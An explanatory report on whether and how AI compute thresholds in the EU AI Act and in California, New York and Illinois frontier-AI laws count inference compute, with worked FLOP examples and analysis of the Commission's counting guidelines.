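# Counting inference compute in AI regulatory thresholds

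## What do compute thresholds count, and what is inference compute?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on the developer of an AI model once the computation behind it passes a fixed amount. The European Union's AI Act sets the amount at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26. Both thresholds count the operations used to make the model, but not those used to run it after release.

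Suppose someone asks a language model to find the bug in a long program. On a quick setting, the model replies with a paragraph within seconds. On its slowest setting, the same model works for three hours, drafting and discarding several explanations before it replies. The second answer may be far better, and it can easily take a thousand times as much computation. The model's training compute is the same in both cases because training ended before anyone asked the question. Lawmakers who based their thresholds on training compute have to decide whether the computation used to answer questions matters and, if so, how to count it.

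### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse the number of FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the first to the distance a car has covered and the second to how fast it goes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. One such chip would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

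A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It reads text as tokens (short words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from those before it. In training, a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model, which takes a prompt and generates tokens one at a time without changing its parameters.

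The cost of each follows from some simple arithmetic. As a token passes through the model, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2P operations per token for this trip, which engineers call the forward pass. Inference consists of nothing but forward passes:

inference compute ≈ 2 × P × tokens processed

Training needs a backward pass as well, because the developer has to find out which way to nudge each parameter. The calculation starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the cost for a single layer with n parameters. The forward pass takes 2n operations. Going back, one calculation finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it will need, and that takes another 2n. A second finds how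 the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which is what the update uses, and takes 2n again. The sum is 6n per token, so for a whole model and D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already used the same accounting, with two operations per parameter per token, tripled to include the backward pass. Many current models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token.

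*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests the training formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives a rough estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. That gap is harmless when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

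The shortcut mainly leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention includes operations that don't involve the model's parameters, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that their number depends on the length of the whole sequence. For GPT-3 and its contemporaries, attention was typically under a tenth of the total. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if training ever moves mainly to sequences of 100,000 tokens or more. A model that reasons for hours can produce sequences that long, so for long reasoning the 2P figure is better treated as a lower bound.

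Here is the bug hunt worked through for a model of Llama's size. The figure of 15.6 trillion training tokens comes from the formula. The other token counts are invented for illustration, and the count for the three hours assumes 50 tokens a second.

| Work done by a 405-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Quick reply | 300 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
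| Three hours of reasoning | 540,000 | 4.4 × 10^17 |
| One day's service to 100 million people, 10,000 tokens each | 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 |

The long answer takes 1,800 times as much computation as the short one, but still only about a ninety-millionth of what training took. Adding it to the training figure would barely change the total. A rule meant to count those three hours has to measure them separately or weight them much more heavily.

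### Three quantities under one name

"Inference compute" can mean at least three things, and arguments about thresholds go wrong when they slide between them.

Developers run inference during training. A developer has a model write solutions or play games, scores the results, and trains on them. The writing and playing is inference, although no customer is involved. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is an extreme case. It learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and that training on the resulting move took 10^11 FLOP, so well over 99% of the computation was inference.

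The 6PD formula misses the inference used to generate training data if D covers only the tokens the model finally trains on. A developer who generates a hundred attempts at a problem and trains on the best one uses 2P per token on each attempt, or 200P for every token kept, compared with 6P for the training step. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a loop in which a developer amplifies a model with a lot of inference, trains a new model to imitate the amplified model's answers directly, and then repeats the process. Any ability gained this way ends up in the parameters, so every later user gets it without repeating that inference. As an indicator of ability, this inference therefore belongs with training compute. Erben and colleagues would count it there whenever the generated material depends on the current state of the model in training, as it does in self-play.

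Per-task inference compute is the computation a model uses on one piece of work after release. It used to vary little between questions of similar length, but that changed with reasoning models, which developers train to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, made the approach prominent. Ord reproduces a chart from OpenAI's announcement showing that o1's results on a hard mathematics test improve with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more computation on the question at hand. A user or developer can adjust the amount of computation per question to suit the task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount for a question that needs only intuition.

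Agents widen the range further. An agent is a model running in a loop, with tools such as a web browser and some memory of earlier steps, and each turn of the loop is a new request to the model. Pistillo and colleagues use "inference compute" for the compute used in a single inference, which is too small a unit to capture an agent's day of work. It is also too small for a technique they mention, in which a user submits the same prompt many times and keeps the best result. Each inference uses the same compute as before, and only the total for the task rises. That total gives some indication of the capability the model showed on one occasion, but it will vary from one use of the same model to the next.

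Aggregate inference compute is all the compute used to run a model over a period, for all users and tasks. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but Pistillo and colleagues note that for widely used systems the sum can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Under the two approximations, training takes 6P operations per token and inference takes 2P, so inference compute matches training compute once the hosts, the companies running the model for users, have processed three tokens for every token of training data. For the model in the table, that is 47 trillion tokens, or 47 days at the invented rate.

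A large aggregate indicates wide use, and so perhaps how many people would be affected by a failure, but it gives very little information about how capable the model is. The trillion tokens in the last row of the table could be a hundred million people's ordinary chats, or fewer than two million three-hour jobs. Using more computation per task can even limit how widely a model is used, because the stock of chips is fixed. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times the computation, the same hardware can handle only 1% as many tasks.

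### The threshold as a filter

A model that crosses a compute threshold may or may not be dangerous. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", though its provider may contest this. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler say such a number should serve as an "initial filter". It picks out a few models for closer scrutiny, and that scrutiny, mostly evaluations of what the model can do, should determine which precautions the developer has to take. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to select very large online platforms for risk assessments.

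Heim and Koessler give six reasons for basing the filter on training compute. The one they call most important is also the most disputed. It holds that more training compute goes with smaller prediction errors, which tend to go with greater capability, and that greater capability increases the potential harm if someone misuses the model or it fails. These links are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

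The other reasons are largely practical. Training compute is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and its dataset, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is under way. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can monitor their use without seeing the model's design or data. Training compute also tracks cost. At the authors' admittedly optimistic rental price, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which keeps most universities and small firms below the threshold. It is also hard to game, because for a given method, a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker and presumably less risky model.

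That last reason holds only as long as training is the main way to increase capability. Pistillo, Heim and colleagues observe that developers could shift some spending from training to inference and build an equally capable system with less training compute. Heim and Koessler had acknowledged that pre-training, the large initial run, might become less decisive, but they expected any shift to be gradual. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because the fine-tuning that follows usually added around 1%. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose post-training took roughly 20% of its compute budget, and conceded that they probably would not have anticipated this a year before.

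They leave out inference after release, arguing that such techniques "would be adopted downstream" and so fall outside a threshold aimed at developers. This reasoning fits a customer who adds a search procedure to someone else's model, but it fits less well when the developer has trained the model to reason at length and sells that reasoning. According to Ord, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

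Still, using inference compute as the first filter would give up much of what made training compute attractive. Heim and Koessler insist that a first filter must be easy to measure early in a model's life, so they rule out using the number of users before deployment. The same objection applies to aggregate inference compute, which is zero until someone serves the model, and to per-task compute, which depends on requests nobody has made yet. Heim and Koessler do see a use for the number of users as a second criterion beside training compute, to catch the most widely used models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is much more critical of rules that stop at the training run, and argues that capability increasingly comes from how people deploy a model. He nonetheless keeps the training threshold as a "pre-screen" and looks for separate mechanisms to govern what happens after release.

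## How do the EU AI Act and its code treat inference compute?

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold refers only to training, so it excludes the computation a model uses after release. However, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, counts much of the inference that a developer runs while building the model. That inference can be enough to push a model over the threshold.

### The wording of the Act

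The threshold is in Article 51. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the current text. Under its first paragraph, a general-purpose model is classed as "with systemic risk", which carries extra duties, if it meets either of two conditions. Either it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The second paragraph contains the 10^25 presumption, which depends on the "cumulative amount of computation used" for the model's training.

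Article 51 doesn't define "cumulative" or mention inference. Under recital 111, the cumulative amount includes compute used for anything "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital gives three examples: pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals are the numbered introductory passages of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which impose no duties by themselves.

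The words "prior to deployment" exclude the computation that hosts use to answer users' requests, no matter how much longer reasoning improves the answers. But the recital counts one kind of inference towards training compute, because it includes the generation of synthetic data, which a model produces through inference for use in training.

### How the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission will apply these words. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

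The counting rules are in Annex A.1, paragraphs 118 to 122. The Commission thinks training methods change too fast for a complete list, so it starts from a general rule. Providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", in particular everything that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

Under paragraph 120, a developer who trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded output. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, inference makes up more than three-quarters of the compute used for each token the developer keeps.

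Paragraph 122 then lists what a provider may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), as long as they are purely diagnostic
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments in generating synthetic data
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs
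- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since providers may be unable to tell it from other public data
- the repetition of calculations whose results the developer did not store, to save memory.

The exemption for distillation covers the compute used to train the parent model, but compute used to run the parent to generate private training text still counts under paragraph 120. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, to generate 5 trillion tokens, and then trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 3 × 10^23. The small model's count is therefore 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 93% is inference by the parent, and it excludes the compute used to train the parent.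 If the company published the text, a literal reading of the rule would reduce the count to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, although the small model would be equally capable.

The wide count applies only to the systemic-risk test. The Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, but for that threshold it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This seems to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

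### Where reinforcement learning fits

The annex doesn't name the scored attempts that a reasoning model writes during reinforcement learning. The better reading is that they count, because the general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and these attempts do. They also fit paragraph 120, since they are model-written text that developers train on and rarely publish. The exemptions for training reward models and value functions (which predict how well an attempt will turn out) support this reading too. Both are typical parts of a reinforcement-learning system, and the Commission would have had little reason to exempt their training if it thought the whole procedure lay outside the count. Low-scoring attempts count as well, and developers often don't really discard them, because the update uses a low score to make similar answers less likely.

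Some cases are less clear. The Commission exempts the training of a reward model but does not mention running one to score millions of attempts, which should count under the general rule. An abandoned reinforcement-learning run appears to be exempt as a failed experiment, unless the team resumes from a version saved halfway through, because part of the run then contributes to the final parameters.

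Customer conversations are a harder case, which the annex doesn't settle. If a provider updates its model using logs of the model's own answers, those answers are private synthetic data, and on a literal reading of paragraph 120, the forward passes that produced them count toward training compute. But the provider ran those passes to serve customers, and under the recital, what counts depends on what an activity was "intended" to do.

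### A worked example

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then has it generate 25 trillion tokens of attempts at mathematics and programming problems for reinforcement learning. After release, the model generates another 25 trillion tokens for customers.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP used | Count under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
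| Writing attempts before release | 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Writing answers after release | 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The model crosses the threshold during the second step, after about 20 trillion tokens of attempts. In practice it would cross sooner, because the table leaves out the compute used to train on the attempts. Training on a tenth of those tokens would add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

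The chips do the same kind of work in the last two steps, but only the attempts before release are used to change the parameters. So if a developer skips those attempts and lets the released model reason for longer, the model's training compute stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, however capable the longer reasoning makes it.

The developer in the example may have to report the model before training it. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, so a developer who already plans the reinforcement learning should include it in the estimate and notify the Commission then. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life.

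That duty continues after release. If the developer released the model straight after pre-training, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and added the reinforcement learning six months later, the new computation would still count toward the model's total. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. This fits the recital only if "prior to deployment" means before the release of the version in question. If it meant before the first release, a developer could release an early version and exempt all later computation.

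### A narrower way to count

The Commission's outside experts proposed excluding more inference. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest three rules, R1 to R3. R1 counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. R2 requires providers to estimate the total in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's design, and to average the results. R3 lets providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it.

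Under R1, compute used for reinforcement-learning loops and self-play counts, but compute used to produce reusable synthetic data does not. A developer can store such data and train different models on it, so the study treats producing it like assembling any other dataset. The experts also point out that the compute behind one good example depends on how strictly the developer filters, since one team may keep the best of 10 responses and another the best of 100. They also do not want the count to favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that make it.

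These objections are reasonable, but the recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative amount of compute, as the study acknowledges. The Commission dealt with the filtering problem by counting every sample, but only partly dealt with the other problem. Paragraph 120 applies to any private synthetic data, so a company that buys such data should also count the forward passes that generated it, but it would need to get that figure from the seller.

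| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts inside a reinforcement-learning loop | Counts, on the better reading | Counts |
| Writing reusable private data | Counts, with discarded samples | Does not count |
| Writing data that is public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
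| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

Whether the 100-billion-parameter model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold can depend on which rule is used. If the model generates the 25 trillion tokens as it learns, both methods give at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If an earlier, frozen model generates them in one batch that the developer could reuse elsewhere, the Commission's count stays the same (assuming the frozen model is the same size), but the study's drops to about 6 × 10^24, plus any compute the developer uses to train on the batch.

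R3 opens another gap by letting providers leave small items out of their detailed accounts. If a model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 for attempts, the attempts would be only 14% of the total, so the provider could leave them out and report a figure below the threshold. The Commission makes no such allowance for small items, though it tolerates a margin of error in the overall estimate.

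Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, to show how much a small item can matter. Its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training, and raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the overall gain marginal but warn that techniques that use so little compute can strongly improve particular abilities, including dangerous ones, which is why R3 lets the regulator demand the figures. Neither method of counting would detect a step of that size by itself.

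### Models below the threshold

A model can belong to the systemic-risk class without reaching 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with more compute than that are presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the first condition in Article 51, but a model that has such capabilities meets the condition whatever its training compute. In practice, someone has to notice a model below the threshold, because its provider may not have to report it. The Commission says that, until it adopts further rules, only the compute threshold and a separate threshold for modified models oblige a provider to notify it. On that reading, a company that trains a highly capable model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission.

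The other route is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include how widely people use the model. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

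The Act deals with models that owe their ability to long reasoning mainly by letting the Commission designate them individually. Erben and colleagues rely on this power for such models, arguing that regulators need not lower the threshold to catch smaller models with dangerous abilities. But designation can come late, because it depends on someone having evidence of what the model can do.

That evidence also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. High-impact capabilities are judged against those of the most advanced models, and a reasoning model might match them when it works for three hours but fall well short when it answers immediately. The Commission's passages on assessing capabilities do not specify how much inference compute to allow. They advise providers who contest a classification to report the expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can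 handle at a time), both of which affect what a model can do after release. The Commission also says it will consider anything beyond training compute that influences capabilities, including benchmark scores. Per-task inference compute can therefore be used as evidence in the assessment, even though it is not included in the compute count.

A provider above the threshold can use the same kind of evidence to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider has to manage.

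### Duties after classification, and the code

Once a model is in the class, inference after release matters because the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission takes to include its use. The Commission expects more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Raising the longest time a released model may spend on a task, for example from ten minutes to ten hours, could reasonably count as such a decision. The longer limit adds nothing to the cumulative count, but it can change what the model is able to do.

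The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains measures that providers may adopt to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.2, the company must give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power.

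This matters for reasoning models because testers who have only enough compute for short answers may miss what the model does with long ones. Even ten thousand of the three-hour jobs from the earlier bug-hunt example would take only about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.01% of the compute used to train that 405-billion-parameter model. Evaluation compute doesn't count towards the threshold because it is diagnostic, so a provider has no reason to test less to stay below it.

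### The dispute over 10^25

Nearly everyone who has pressed the Commission about the threshold wants it changed, and the pressure has mostly been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

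Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They think it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators have limited staff to evaluate them. They also think 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by August 2026 are extremely uncertain. Across all the dates they examined, the projections ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models.

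They would keep reviewing the threshold after 10^26, either twice a year or through continuous assessment by an expert body, because they estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes only about a year and a half. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute. But for models that become dangerous at smaller scales, they prefer other tools, such as designation, to a lower threshold.

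If the threshold rose to 10^26, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 470 trillion tokens of attempts to reach it, almost nineteen times as many as in the example. More models that gained their ability from reinforcement learning and long reasoning would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to find them one by one. The study lists reasoning at inference time among the developments that have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. A higher threshold may still be right if the regulator is short of staff, but it would make designation more important.

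The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it must adopt delegated acts when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. These are amendments the legislature has authorised it to make. It can also add benchmarks and indicators under the same paragraph, so it could arguably introduce a measure of inference compute this way.

By April 2026 it had not committed itself. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. That summer the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models stayed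 on schedule. The threshold also stayed the same. On 23 November 2026, the AI Act Service Desk still showed 10^25, in a text consolidated as of 27 July.

The European Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by December 2026. There is also no clear sign of new guidelines, although the Commission has promised to review the existing ones when technology or experience requires it. In May 2026 its web page for the guidelines offered only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this looks like a mistake because the known guidelines are dated exactly a year earlier.

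The Commission's AI Office is still collecting evidence that could inform a review. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the office presented a survey of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. The survey covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

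## How do US laws treat inference compute?

Three US states have passed laws that place duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, and all three set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. None counts the inference a model performs for users after release, but all three count reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference before release.

### Where 10^26 comes from

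The figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including the model's safety test results and how the company protected its parameters from theft. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both numbers were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

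The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Its owner could use the same chips to train or serve a model, but the order specified capacity "for training AI", so this test was about training too.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state legislatures kept its threshold and wording. Because the wording includes integer operations, a developer can't get under the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

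Other federal texts also measure training compute. The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, in force since January 2025, bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 for biological sequence data). Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving smaller systems, down to 10^23. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to put "advanced" systems, defined by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, through a federal testing programme. None of the executive order, the Treasury rule and this bill counts inference after deployment. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the think tank Third Way, calls training compute the most common legal way to define a frontier model.

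### One definition in three statutes

California acted first, enacting SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count must include compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

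The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to use the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
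| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations of training | Over 10^26 operations of training | Over 10^26 operations of training |
| Later work that counts | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | The same | The same |
| Inference during training | Not named; probably counts within reinforcement learning | The same | The same |
| Inference after deployment | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
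| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | The same | The same |
| First official report that can propose changes | By 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, New York's law at first covered models that passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered any model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation. This rule covered a model trained on a larger model's outputs because of its origin, so nobody had to count the inference that produced those outputs. The amendments removed both the distillation rule and the cost test, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own count passes 10^26 operations.

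### Does the count include inference during training?

None of the three statutes directly addresses whether the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning count toward the compute threshold. The better reading is that they do, because the statutes refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, and a developer can't do reinforcement learning without having the model produce something to score. The word "include" also means the statutes' list of what counts need not be complete.

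The definition covers the computing power used to train the model, and a developer could argue for a narrower reading in which only the operations that update the parameters count as training. That reading is harder to reconcile with a text that names reinforcement learning, because it leaves out a necessary part of a process that the legislature said to count.

Whether a law applies can depend on whether it counts the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer trains it on a tenth of them, which takes another 1.2 × 10^25. Pre-training and the reinforcement learning updates total 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for the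 model to be a frontier model. Counting the attempts as well raises the total to about 1.3 × 10^26, which is enough.

Synthetic data is a harder case because the statutes don't mention it. If an earlier, frozen model generates those 40 trillion tokens as a data set before training begins, the developer can argue that generating them was neither part of the "original training run" nor a modification of an existing model. Computing "for" the training run might include preparing its data, but a court could reasonably rule either way.

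### Why inference after release stays out

Once the developer in this example releases the model, users might have it process 300 trillion tokens. That would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold, but none of it would be added to the count because serving a model doesn't train it.

Further reinforcement learning after release would, however, count toward the threshold. The statutes include "any subsequent" training of this kind and set no cut-off at release, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it through updates.

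The phrase "other material modifications" probably doesn't cover inference compute, though it is the only phrase that might seem to. A developer who gives a released model new tools and raises its time limit from ten minutes to ten hours has arguably modified it materially. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, here fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the model's parameters. Even if a court read the phrase broadly, the statutes would count only the compute used to make the modification, which is close to zero for a new time limit, and not the compute used to run the ten-hour jobs.

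Under these laws, the duties fall on the company that trained the model, which may not be the one running it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act. A cloud company could therefore use more compute running a model than its developer used to train it and still have no duties as a frontier developer under the act.

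When one company modifies another's model, California's and New York's laws may leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the result a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on the natural reading neither company has done so. Illinois's definition omits that phrase and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so the second company would have a weaker defence there.

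### What the revenue test changes

A company above the compute threshold is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue. It must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

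Only a "large frontier developer", one with revenue over $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York's attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

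A company's revenue can rise with the amount of inference it sells, so the revenue test partly reflects how widely its models are used. But high revenue doesn't bring a model under the laws if it was trained with too little compute. A company that earns billions from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is outside all three laws (unless it has also trained a model above the compute threshold), no matter how long the model reasons or how many people use it.

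### Duties that reach inference without counting it

For the companies they cover, the laws also regulate internal use of a model before any outsider has access. This use consists of inference, such as agents writing code for the company's own researchers. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before it deploys a frontier model or uses it "extensively internally", though none of the laws defines how much use is extensive. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

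The framework must also set out how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The statutes let the developer choose whether to count a large increase in reasoning time as a trigger. Including it would be sensible if the increase gives the model new dangerous abilities.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. Its first recommendations are due to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The department invited public comments until the end of May 2026 on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which also reproduces the mandate. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed the deadline but no filed report on its page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

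The statute gives five things to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether people can tell before they begin to train or deploy a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
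- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three favour training compute, which Heim and Koessler recommended for much the same reasons. A developer could set a limit on compute per task before deployment, but an outsider would have trouble checking how the model runs on private hardware.

The department's basic task, however, gives it a reason to count inference compute. It must ensure that the definition of a frontier model continues to apply to models "at the frontier" of AI development. If models with less training compute reach the frontier through long reasoning, a definition based on training alone will not cover them. The criteria are only considerations, so the department can still recommend an inference measure, but they give it a reason to prefer other fixes, such as a lower training threshold.

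The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), comments to the experts advising California before SB 53 passed, listed "the growing impact of inference scaling" among the developments that could make training thresholds obsolete, along with distillation and better algorithms. The institute accepted that lawmakers need some threshold but concluded that they should expect to update it.

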